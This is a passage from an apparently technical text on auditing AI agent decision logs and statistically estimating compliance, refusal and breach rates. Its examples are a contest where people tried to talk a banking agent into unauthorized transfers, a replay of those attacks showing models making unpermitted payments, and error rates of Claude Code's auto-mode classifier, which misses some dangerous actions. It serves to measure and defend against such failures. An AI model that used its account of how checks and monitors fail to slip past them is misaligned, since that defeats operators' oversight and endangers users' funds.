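In State E, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nian and colleagues define the *action coverage rate* as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. If the agent sent the fourth email, its coverage is 75%, but if a person sent it, coverage is 100%. A gateway record of which program sent each message could have shown whether the fourth came from the agent.

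The evidence about `tx-23` is enough to contradict the March claim, because the claim was about every email. Zhao and colleagues prove that this verdict is correct under their model whenever the records establish that an action in scope occurred and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. The gateway shows that `tx-23` was delivered, and the agent's own log helps by showing that the agent, rather than a person using its account, sent it.

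Supporting the claim would take far more evidence. Suppose the gateway's log is complete for March and contains 60 deliveries from the agent. The auditor would have to match all 60 to grants that were valid at the time. If 59 matched and the last was like `tx-31`, the verdict would be "undecidable" despite the 59 matches. An operator who expects occasional failures would do better to claim a compliance rate than to claim that every email complies.

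### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it. Real gateways, like agents, can lose entries through crashes and failed exports. If the agent's log and the gateway's log both lacked the same unapproved email, the logs would match and the auditor would wrongly find the claim supported. The auditor could also find a violation where there was none, because some mail systems rewrite attachments when they scan them for viruses, and a hash the gateway computed after the scan wouldn't match the hash in the grant.

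An operator can test a gateway by sending a few hundred known messages through it and checking that the log records each one correctly. This would reveal a common fault but probably not a rare one. A third record is stronger evidence, which is why the provider's stored copies were valuable in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

The assumption that no action can bypass the second writer is harder to meet. The firm's gateway may log every message sent through the company mail system, but an agent with a web browser could use a webmail site instead. The March claim would cover that email, but the gateway would have no entry for it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that supporting a claim requires an independent record and something more, such as a gateway that no action can avoid.

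To establish that, an auditor needs evidence that the agent had no other route, such as network rules that blocked webmail throughout March and mail credentials that only the gateway held. The settings that were of little use in State A help here because they can show what the agent was unable to do. Dai and colleagues' ledger has the same weakness, since it depends on an honest operator and a sandbox that blocks other routes to the model.

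In the email case, the firm's identity team supplies the server's log and its IT department supplies the gateway's log. The paper treats both logs as independent because the audited party is only the agent and the team that runs it. That may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but a customer in a dispute with the firm has less reason to accept the logs as independent, because the same managers could order changes to all three logs. A delivery record from the recipient's mail provider would be more convincing.

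The model also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues' altered harness both omitted and invented actions. For `tx-23`, the agent's own entry attributes the email to the agent. If someone had forged that entry, a person might have sent the email, which would put it outside the claim. Companies rarely have a reason to forge evidence against themselves, but an intruder or an employee hiding a mistake might.

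Another assumption is that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's owner. If someone approved an action using a stolen password, the assumption would be false, but the records would still agree.

Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested their method on real logs. They propose starting with complete records that contain known violations, then deleting fields and entries to see how often auditors reach the right verdict and how often they wrongly report a violation. They also recommend that operators name a second writer for each type of consequential action and compare the two records routinely, rather than waiting for an incident. The second record should contain only the fields that the verdict needs.

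The "undecidable" verdict could reward bad record-keeping, because a firm that expects the server's log to contradict its claim would get a better verdict if that log disappeared. Reporting the loss separately, as Zhao and colleagues advise, makes losing the log less attractive, but they leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. A buyer could settle this in advance with a contract that treats any action without a matching grant as unapproved, which would give the operator a reason to keep the log.

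## Estimating rates from a few thousand decisions

To test a claimed compliance rate, such as "at least 99% of refunds had an approval", an auditor has to decide what to count and then work out how much chance could have affected the result. The effect can be large when there are only a few thousand decisions.

The public contest to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers, reported in March 2026, is a useful example because Uchibeke published several different counts from it. It had five tiers with different policies and a $5,000 prize for beating the strictest. OAP made 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions, including 2,419 denials. Uchibeke founded the company that ran the contest and makes the product it tested.

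### Choosing the denominator

Dividing denials by decisions gives a denial rate of 54.5%. The rates for the separate tiers look nothing like it. (The counts for tiers 2 to 4 follow by subtraction.)

| Tier | Decisions | Denials | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, permissive | 586 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,940 | 503 | 25.9% |
| 5, strictest | 1,911 | 1,911 | 100% |
| All | 4,437 | 2,419 | 54.5% |

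All 1,911 decisions at the strictest tier were denials, and they make up 43% of all decisions. Without them, the denial rate falls to 508 of 2,526, or about 20%. If participants had triggered twice as many decisions at that tier, the overall denial rate would have risen to 68% with no change in any policy. The 54.5% rate therefore depends mainly on which tiers people chose to attack.

The denials also have different causes. In 173 of them, the reason code was `oap.evaluation_error`, meaning the request was malformed and the check couldn't evaluate it. An analyst should include these when estimating how often the check stopped a call, but should probably exclude them when estimating how often people requested a forbidden payment.

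At the permissive tier, Uchibeke reports 788 attempts, 586 decisions, 581 allows and 588 wins, where a win is an attempt that ended in a transfer. These counts answer at least two questions:

- How often did an attempt lead to a transfer? 588 of 788 attempts, or 74.6%.
- How often did the check allow a transfer that the model requested? 581 of 586 decisions, or 99.1%.

The seven early wins have no logged decision, so dividing the 588 wins by the 586 decisions would give an impossible success rate of 100.3%.

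Leaving out those seven wins gives 581 of 781, or 74.4%. The change is tiny, but the method is wrong because it removes successes from the early period and keeps any failures. An analyst should instead exclude every attempt made before full logging began, which requires knowing the date of each attempt.

None of the 581 allows was a mistake by the check. The permissive policy accepted any recipient and had high limits, so the 74.6% mostly reflects how often participants persuaded the model. Uchibeke contrasts it with a 0% success rate at the strictest tier. Since the two tiers had different policies, the contrast shows that the check enforced the policy it was given, not that it fixed a 74.6% error rate.

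### Intervals for a proportion

In the contest, 588 of the 788 attempts succeeded, a rate of 74.6%. This rate needs a margin of error only when someone uses it to predict how often further attempts by similar people would succeed. The usual margin is a *95% confidence interval*, a range computed by a method whose ranges would include the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

The standard formulas assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of success. That is a simplification for the contest, where people often made several attempts in one session, so the intervals given here are probably too narrow.

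The best-known formula relies on the normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed proportion in n trials, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This works well for large samples and moderate rates. But if no trial succeeds, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if success were known to be impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations of AI models, with the true success rates set in advance. With 100 trials, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

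They recommend the *Wilson interval*, among others, for small samples. For x successes in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

The formula for the centre adds almost two successes and two failures to the data, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. For 588 wins in 788 attempts:

1. z² is 3.84, so the centre is 589.92/791.84, or 74.5%.
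2. x(n − x)/n is 588 × 200/788, or 149.24. Adding z²/4 gives 150.20, and the square root is 12.26.
3. The half-width is 1.96/791.84 × 12.26, or 3.0 percentage points.
4. The interval is 71.5% to 77.5%.

The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which 588 or more wins would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 588 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. In this example it runs from 71.4% to 77.6%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's. Statistical software can compute both.

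| Result | Normal formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 wins in 788 attempts | 71.6% to 77.7% | 71.5% to 77.5% | 71.4% to 77.6% |
| 5 denials in 586 decisions | 0.11% to 1.60% | 0.36% to 1.98% | 0.28% to 1.98% |
| 0 breaches in 879 attempts | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.44% | 0% to 0.42% |

The choice of method makes almost no difference for the 588 wins. It matters for the five denials, even though the sample they come from is not much smaller, because the normal formula needs a reasonable number of both outcomes.

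The overall denial rate of 54.5% has a narrow Wilson interval, 53.1% to 56.0%, but the rate is not useful because none of the tier rates in the earlier table falls inside that interval. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval without making the overall rate more useful.

### No breaches in 879 attempts

Participants made 879 attempts at the strictest tier, and none led to a transfer. The exact interval for this result splits its 5% error equally between a lower and an upper limit. With no breaches, the lower limit is always zero, so statisticians usually assign the whole 5% to the upper limit and calculate a one-sided bound.

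1. Suppose each attempt independently has a probability p of causing a breach. The probability that n attempts cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 879, the bound is 0.34%, or about 1 in 294. A higher breach rate is possible, but it would have produced 879 failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

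When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, because taking logarithms in step 2 gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 879 attempts, this again gives 0.34%. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three* and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also allows other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound, which is 0.52% for the contest.

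The rule also applies to part of a sample, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and sex groups in drug trials. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 refunds without an error, 60 of them in a foreign currency. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% for all refunds but about 5% for those in a foreign currency. An operator who quoted only the 0.1% would overstate what the log shows about foreign-currency refunds.

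The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. The 0.34% is a bound on how often an attempt would succeed. The 879 attempts led to 1,911 decisions, and using decisions as the trials gives a bound of 0.16% on how often a decision would wrongly allow a transfer. Some attempts may never have reached the check because the model declined to request a transfer. If that happened in a quarter of them, roughly as at the permissive tier, only about 659 attempts tested the check, and the bound would be 0.45%. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, later dropped empty submissions and counted 853 attempts at this level, which raises the 0.34% bound only to 0.35%.

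All of these bounds assume that someone would have noticed a breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Detection was easy in the contest, since a participant who succeeded would presumably have claimed the $5,000. In ordinary use, a refund to the wrong customer might go unnoticed for months, so finding no complaints is weaker evidence than finding no mismatches with the payment processor's records.

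### How many trials a rare event needs

The same equation gives the number of trials an operator needs before they are likely to see a rare event. The chance that an event with probability p appears at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). If p is 1 in 1,000, the operator needs 2,995 trials, rounded up.

| Probability per trial | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 879 trials | Chance of seeing it in 4,437 trials |
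|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 58.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8.4% | 35.8% |

An agent that makes 50 decisions a day would take two months to reach 2,995 and about 20 months to reach 29,956. Over 20 months the operator would probably have changed the model, the tools or the policy, so the early decisions might be weak evidence about the current system.

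Seeing the event once doesn't establish its rate either. After one event in 2,995 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 538, a range that spans a factor of about 200.

A buyer might require an operator to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments are wrong. With 2,995 test payments, the operator passes only if none is wrong. If the true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of passing is only 22%, so the test would usually fail a system that meets the requirement. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing is 74%. To be likely to pass, an operator therefore needs either a system with an error rate far below the limit or many more test payments.

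### What a zero means for a fixed rule

The 0.34% bound is based on each attempt having a small random chance of success, but OAP's rules are deterministic. If the policy gives the agent no capability to make payments, the algorithm denies every payment request, so repeating the request a thousand times adds no information about the rule.

The 879 attempts did test the implementation. A bug can make software depart from its specification, and a harness can execute a call without running the check. At the strictest tier, 150 of the denials were evaluation errors, caused by requests with missing fields or values of the wrong type. A badly written check might have let some of these requests through, so they are probably more informative than 150 ordinary transfer requests.

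Suppose a bug made the software allow any amount written in scientific notation, such as `5e2` for 500. Requests in that form would always succeed, and all others would always fail. If no participant tried that form, the bug would not show up in 879 attempts, although one deliberate test would find it.

The bound still applies to the share of attempts, by people like these participants, that would find such a bug. That is of little use to an operator, because whoever finds the bug can then use it on every attempt. Uchibeke also says that the participants favored persuasion over technical attacks, so they may have been unlikely to try odd number formats. For a fixed rule, a list of the kinds of input and the routes that testers tried is more useful than a large number of similar attempts.

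The March paper describes the strictest policy in two ways, which makes the zero harder to interpret. One passage says the agent has "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, so no transfer could succeed. Another says the policy permits transfers within the passport's allowed recipients and currency limits. In that case, a small payment to an approved recipient might have been allowed, and 1,911 denials would mean that every request named a forbidden recipient, asked for too much or had some other fault.

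*APort Vault* supports the first description. It says the strictest tier has an empty list of capabilities, and Uchibeke calls that tier's zero "structural rather than empirical". The reason codes only partly fit this. The published algorithm should return `oap.unknown_capability` for an active passport with an empty list. That code accounts for 1,453 denials across all five tiers, but the strictest tier alone had 1,911, so at least 458 of its denials had a different code. Evaluation errors explain 150 of these, leaving at least 308 unexplained.

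The remainder may have arisen because the company changed the policy during the contest, the software ran its tests in a different order from the published algorithm, or a second code covered the same fault. If each decision record contained the policy version, an analyst could count the decisions made under each version to check whether a policy change explains the remainder.

### Error rates for automatic approval in Claude Code

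The formulas are better suited to a check that relies on an AI model, because such a check can make errors that no written rule predicts. Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most approval prompts with a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to block an action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the classifier's error rates on three datasets. Anthropic, which makes the product, ran these tests itself. It published percentages, so the counts in the table are calculated from them and rounded to the nearest whole number.

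| Dataset | Actions | Type of error | Errors | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% (40) | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% (57) | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 17% (9) | 9.4% to 29.7% |

The last row matters most for judging the risk in normal use, but it has by far the smallest sample. Its 17% error rate must mean 9 errors out of 52, since no other whole number of errors rounds to 17%. The exact interval is 8.2% to 30.3%, so the classifier might miss anywhere from about one such action in twelve to almost one in three.

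Even the count of nine is uncertain. The classifier runs a fast filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reports that the filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, but no whole number of misses gives that rate, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The published rates may be averages over several runs. Running the classifier repeatedly on the same 52 actions would show how much its results vary, but would add no new actions to the sample.

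Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of 17% would take roughly 220 actions. These are hard to collect, because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it. Anthropic took its examples from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from having just 52 examples, and a different kind of example can give a very different rate. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of a stress test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) in scenarios that varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage an error could do. If that summary is accurate, the gap from 17% is too large to be due to chance, and the choice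 of scenarios probably explains much of it.

The two error rates also have different denominators, since the 0.4% is a share of harmless actions and the 17% is a share of dangerous ones. Neither measures what share of the blocks in a log were justified. Suppose 200 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block 166 of them, along with about 399 of the 99,800 harmless actions, so only 29% of the blocks would have stopped a dangerous action. The other 34 dangerous actions would be logged as ordinary allow decisions, and an analyst who reviewed only the denials would miss them.

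Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives raw counts from a larger study. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, so the denominator for both rates is 1,053. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6% (Wilson interval 11.6% to 15.8%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0% (86.9% to 90.7%).

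The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their 13.6% average therefore depends on how long the study's sessions were, much as the contest's overall denial rate depends on which tiers people attacked. A company whose developers work in longer sessions should expect a lower average.

Anthropic also reports that in tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code through hidden instructions succeeded while auto mode was on. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can respond differently to the same attack on another try, so it makes sense to put an upper bound on the success rate. For 720 independent attempts, that bound is 0.42%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always turn out the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent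 trials, and the bound rises to 4.1%.

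## Repeated attempts, selection and fair comparison

Decision logs often contain repeats, as those 720 hijacking attempts did. Someone who fails to get a payment out of an agent usually tries again with slightly different wording, and a model may resend a denied request. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke replayed the contest's attacks on 14 models. At the strictest tier, models requested a payment in 4,960 runs, and the check issued 9,385 denials. An analyst who treats each denial as a separate trial will overstate how much the log shows.

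### Effective sample size

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between sessions. If ρ is 0, two decisions from one session are no more alike than two from different sessions. If ρ is 1, every decision in a session has the same result, so a second decision adds no information.

For n decisions in sessions that average m decisions each, the *effective sample size* is the number of independent decisions that would give an equally precise estimate:

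effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The March contest produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. Assume that ρ is 0.5.

1. The average session has 4,437/1,151 = 3.85 decisions.
2. The divisor, which statisticians call the *design effect*, is 1 + 2.85 × 0.5 = 2.43.
3. The effective sample size is 4,437/2.43, or about 1,830.

Margins of error grow in proportion to the square root of the design effect. That square root is 1.56 here, so the margin around the contest's 54.5% denial rate widens from 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

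The 0.5 is an assumption, because Uchibeke hasn't published the correlation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 when agents repeatedly attempted the same questions from GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks. The contest's effective sample would be about 2,380 at the lowest of those values and 1,380 at the highest. But repeated runs of one question aren't the same as one person's session, so the measurements show only that 0.5 is plausible. An operator with the full log can calculate the design effect from the data, and then the correlation, ρ = (design effect − 1)/(m − 1).

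The simple formula also assumes that sessions have similar lengths. When they don't, m should be the sum of the squared session lengths divided by n, a term that also appears in the more general formula in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials*. Suppose 1,051 of the contest's sessions had two decisions each and the other 100 averaged about 23. The average would still be 3.85, but the long sessions would dominate the result, raising the corrected m to 13.2 and reducing the effective sample to only about 620, fewer than the number of sessions.

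Even sessions may not be independent. *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, Uchibeke's post on the company's blog, reports that the 1,151 sessions came from 459 internet addresses. Grouping by address, again with ρ at 0.5, gives an effective sample of about 830. An address only roughly identifies a person, since people in an office can share one address and one person can use several.

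The same post claims that 3,738 decisions at the restricted tiers are enough to support conclusions "at the 99% confidence interval". But an analyst can compute a 99% interval from any amount of data. The useful measure is the interval's width, which depends largely on how many separate attackers there were.

### Resampling whole sessions

An analyst can get an interval without assuming a value for ρ by using a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. For a decision log, the draws should be of whole sessions:

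1. From a log of 200 sessions, draw 200 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some sessions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every decision in each drawn session, and calculate the rate.
3. Repeat this 1,500 times or so.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Suppose those 200 sessions contain 800 refunds, ten of them wrong, all in one session. About 37% of the resamples will omit that session and contain no errors, while some will include it two or three times, so the interval runs from 0 to 30 errors. Resampling the 800 refunds one at a time would give about 4 to 17, because it treats the ten errors as unrelated events. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason.

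Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for correlation between results in the same group. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. On another test of the same kind, it was only 1.10 times as large.

Neither method works well with few sessions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for formulas like Miller's. With fewer groups, these formulas give margins that are too narrow. If a log has no errors, the bootstrap and the normal formula both give an interval of 0 to 0, so an analyst has to use an upper bound instead, counting each session as one trial.

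### The September 2026 replay

By August 2026 the contest had collected 4,750 attempts. Uchibeke removed 372 empty submissions and 7 containing personal information, which left 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions. The replay sent each attack to 14 models from 8 companies, under the policy of the tier where the participant had used it. Each model received the final message alone and, separately, the whole sequence of messages. Each version ran once with OAP's policy check and once without it.

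That makes 244,776 planned evaluations, of which 225,964 finished. A simulated bank carried out the payments. The software counted an *unpermitted transfer* whenever the bank paid a recipient the policy didn't allow, so nobody had to judge the outcome.

Levels 2 to 4, the contest's middle tiers, allow payments to some recipients and forbid others.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
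|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Bank made a payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Unpermitted transfer | 140 | 0 |

Payments went through in 25,370 evaluations, so the check didn't reach zero by refusing everything. It examined 25,640 calls and denied 187, including 148 that named a forbidden recipient and would otherwise have gone to the bank.

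Uchibeke reports the other two levels separately. Level 1 permits any recipient, so a payment there breaks no rule. Level 5 permits no payments, but its prompt told the models to call the payment tool and told them that a guard would intercept the call. Models obtained payments in 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations without the check and in none of 20,109 with it. The result confirms that the software enforced the policy, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could fool a model.

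No attack succeeded at Levels 2 to 4, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.0043% if each evaluation counts as a trial. But the 69,297 evaluations replayed attacks from only 790 sessions, and the rule of three gives 3/790, or 0.38% per session. Uchibeke quotes the per-session bound, which is the better guide to a new attacker's chance of success because testing the same person's attack on more models doesn't add attackers. At Level 5, where the attacks came from 210 sessions, the bound is 1.4% per session.

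The 140 transfers without the check were even more concentrated. They came from 24 of the 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. About 37% of bootstrap resamples omit that session and contain roughly half as many transfers. The total of 140 is therefore a poor basis for predicting how often a different group of attackers would succeed.

Five of the 14 models made no unpermitted transfers even without the check, but choosing one of them may not be enough. Uchibeke argues that the attacks may not have suited those models, and that success on one model rarely carried over to others. No attack at these levels succeeded against more than five models. The statistics alone can't show that the check is safer than a model with no unpermitted transfers, because each such model faced attacks from practically the same sessions, so its zero has about the same 0.38% upper bound as the check's.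 The stronger reason to trust the check is that its rule compares the recipient with a list and gives the same answer every time.

The replay also used a local copy of OAP instead of the company's hosted service. The two agreed on all 100 cases compared, which still allows for disagreement in up to 3% of cases. The local copy enforced an extra requirement at Level 4 that the published policy lacks, so the zero at that level isn't direct evidence about the published version. Uchibeke, whose company makes OAP, ran the study alone but has released the data and the analysis script, so outsiders can recompute the main counts, though not the reasons for the denials.

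### Comparing like with like

The totals of 140 transfers without the check and 0 with it don't cover the same runs. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 never ran the full message sequences with the check, and Qwen3.8 Max ran only some of them. All three were among the seven models that failed against one group of 103 related attacks. That group accounted for 112 of the 140 transfers, and all but one of those 112 happened in replays of the full message sequence. The total without the check therefore includes transfers from runs that had no counterpart with the check.

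A *matched comparison* removes this problem by using only runs that have a counterpart in the other condition. Uchibeke matched runs by model, attack and form of replay, which gave 68,970 matched triples. In these, models made 105 unpermitted transfers without the check and none with it. The other 35 of the 140 unpermitted transfers happened in runs with no match.

Only pairs with different results help to show whether the check matters. If it made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either side. McNemar's test, the standard test for this, assumes the pairs are independent, but these aren't. A cautious analyst can count sessions instead. Even if all 105 transfers came from ten sessions, the probability of all ten favouring the same side by chance would be 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%.

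Matching also makes small differences easier to detect. In the matched runs, models requested a payment 25,362 times without the check and 25,420 times with it, a difference of 0.084 percentage points. The results differed in 1,220 pairs. In 639 of these, only the run with the check requested a payment, and in the other 581, only the run without it did. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.10 points, because the many attacks that gave the same result on both sides cancel out. It would have been about 0.51 points if the two sides had used different attacks. Uchibeke's interval, which also allows for clustering by session, runs from −0.020 to +0.189 points, so the check had little or no effect on how often models requested a payment.

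The March comparison between the permissive and strictest tiers had none of these safeguards, and participants chose which tier to attack. Uchibeke called this a "natural controlled comparison" but acknowledged that it was observational and that the strictest tier attracted more persistent attackers, which would make the check look worse than it was. Other participants may have given up early, which would have the opposite effect. On CTFtime (2026), a site that lists security contests, one participant asked the organisers during the event whether the top level was solvable. Uchibeke answered that it was solvable only by bypassing the check. It is impossible to tell from the logs which effect was larger.

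The replay allows a fair comparison between having a check and not having one, but not between levels. Models requested payments in 0.1% of evaluations at Level 3 and 79.4% at Level 4, but each attack ran at only one level, so the policy, the prompt and the attackers all differed between levels. A replay also can't show how people would adapt to a different model or policy, because the participants wrote their messages in reply to one agent in March.

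Operators face the same problem when they change a policy. If denials fall from 8% in May to 5% in June under a new version, the new rules may be looser, or customers may have asked for different things. If the check is deterministic, the operator can run both versions on the calls logged in May and list every call for which they give different results. This works only if the decision records include the arguments and other inputs the policy read.

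### Finding wrongful refusals

The check allowed 99.27% of the calls at Levels 2 to 4, but Uchibeke warns against reading that as a measure of accuracy, because every request in the replay came from an attack and none came from ordinary customers. A check that blocked every refund in a foreign currency could get a perfect score against attackers and still be useless to a shop with foreign customers.

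Estimating how often a check refuses legitimate requests requires a log of ordinary use and people to review it. Rerunning a deterministic check can confirm that it applied its rule correctly, but reviewers have to decide whether the business would have wanted that result.

Suppose a shop's log for one quarter contains 3,700 allows and 300 denials, and the shop can review only 300 of these decisions. A simple random sample would include only about 22 denials. A *stratified sample* draws separately from each group, so the shop can review 150 allows and 150 denials. Suppose the reviews come out as follows.

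| Decision | In the log | Reviewed | Found legitimate | Estimate for the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 3,700 | 150 | 147 (98%) | 3,626 legitimate, 74 not |
| Deny | 300 | 150 | 30 (20%) | 60 legitimate, 240 not |

The log contains an estimated 3,686 legitimate requests, of which the check allowed 3,626 and refused 60, or 1.6%. An analyst who forgot to scale up the samples would divide 30 by 177 and report 17%. In the same table, about 314 requests were not legitimate, and the check allowed 74 of them, a miss rate of 24%.

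The estimate of wrongful refusals is fairly precise, at roughly 1.2% to 2.2%. The miss rate is much less certain because reviewers found only three wrongly allowed requests in a sample of 150. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, or about 25 to 210 wrongly allowed requests in the log. If misses are the main concern, the shop should review about four allowed requests for each denied one. It could also group the allowed requests by amount or type of recipient and review more of the riskier ones. Escalated requests need their own group.

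Before the first review, the shop should write down what counts as legitimate, fix the sample size and draw the sample with a random number generator. Reviewers should see the request, the user's instructions and the policy's purpose, but not whether the check allowed the request, because the decision could influence them. Two people should label each request separately. Each sampled entry should keep its session identifier so the analyst can resample whole sessions.

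The sample can't include requests that never reached the check. If the model refused a legitimate refund by itself, the decision log has no entry for it. Finding those cases would require a second sample, drawn from the transcripts.

### Errors in the labels

Reviewing thousands of entries by hand is slow, so operators often ask a second AI model to label them. In the replay, two models acted as judges and read the transcripts. Their agreement, measured by *Cohen's kappa* (κ), was 0.772. If p₀ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

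κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall value is 0.772, but values vary widely by level, from 0.991 at Level 1 to 0.167 at Level 3.

Two judges can agree on almost every record and still have a low κ. Suppose each flags 10 of 1,000 records, but they have only 2 flagged records in common. They agree on 984 records, or 98.4%, but chance would produce 98.0%, so κ is just 0.19. Models requested payments in only 13 of 15,969 evaluations at Level 3 without the check, so the judges had very few requests to find.

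Agreement between two judges doesn't establish accuracy, because both can make the same mistake. Uchibeke tested the two judges against the bank's executed payments. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes, while Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4% and missed 3,356. The main results don't depend on either judge. Uchibeke had promised to compare the judges with human labels on about 300 evaluations but did not finish in time, so their accuracy on questions that the payment records can't answer remains unknown.

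If a judge's error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of true cases that the judge flags. *Specificity*, c, is the share of other records that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is π, the judge flags true cases at a rate of sπ and makes false alarms at a rate of (1 − c)(1 − π). The total share of flagged records is therefore

p = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

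Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI judges:

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 64.4% flags 120 of 4,000 decisions, or 3%, as unauthorized.

| Specificity | Corrected rate | Unauthorized decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4.5% | 180 |
| 98% | 1.6% | 64 |
| 97% | 0% | 0 |

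When events are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity, because a few false alarms in every hundred ordinary records can outnumber the real cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c is close to 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero.

People estimate s and c from a labelled sample, so both estimates have a margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows how to include it. A model judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94 on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers ran a bootstrap that resampled whole papers and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity each time. An analyst could do the same, resampling sessions instead of papers. But 91 out of 94 is consistent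 with a specificity from 91% to 99%, and that range would make the correction useless for a log in which the judge flags 3% of entries. When the events are rare, analysts need a much larger set of labelled ordinary records.

The method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate everywhere. The spread in κ between levels is a reason to doubt this for the replay, so an analyst should estimate the error rates separately for each kind of request.

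*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges for agents that handle transactions, argues that when a judge flags nothing, the reported rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without human labels. Knowing the judge's sensitivity would make a bound possible. With a sensitivity of 20% and no flags in 3,000 independent records, the true rate is probably below 0.5%, five times the 0.1% bound for a judge that misses nothing. But the 20% has to come from human labels on similar records and use the same unit as the rate. The study's figure of about one in five counts patterns of failure, not individual conversation turns, so the study presents the resulting correction only as a rough illustration.

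### Looking at a growing log

An operator who checks the error rate every week will eventually see an alarming week by chance. An ordinary 5% test used once gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced looks at the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with fifty it is about 32%. Similarly, a vendor that keeps testing and publishes on the first day the result looks good is more likely to report a good result that arose by chance.

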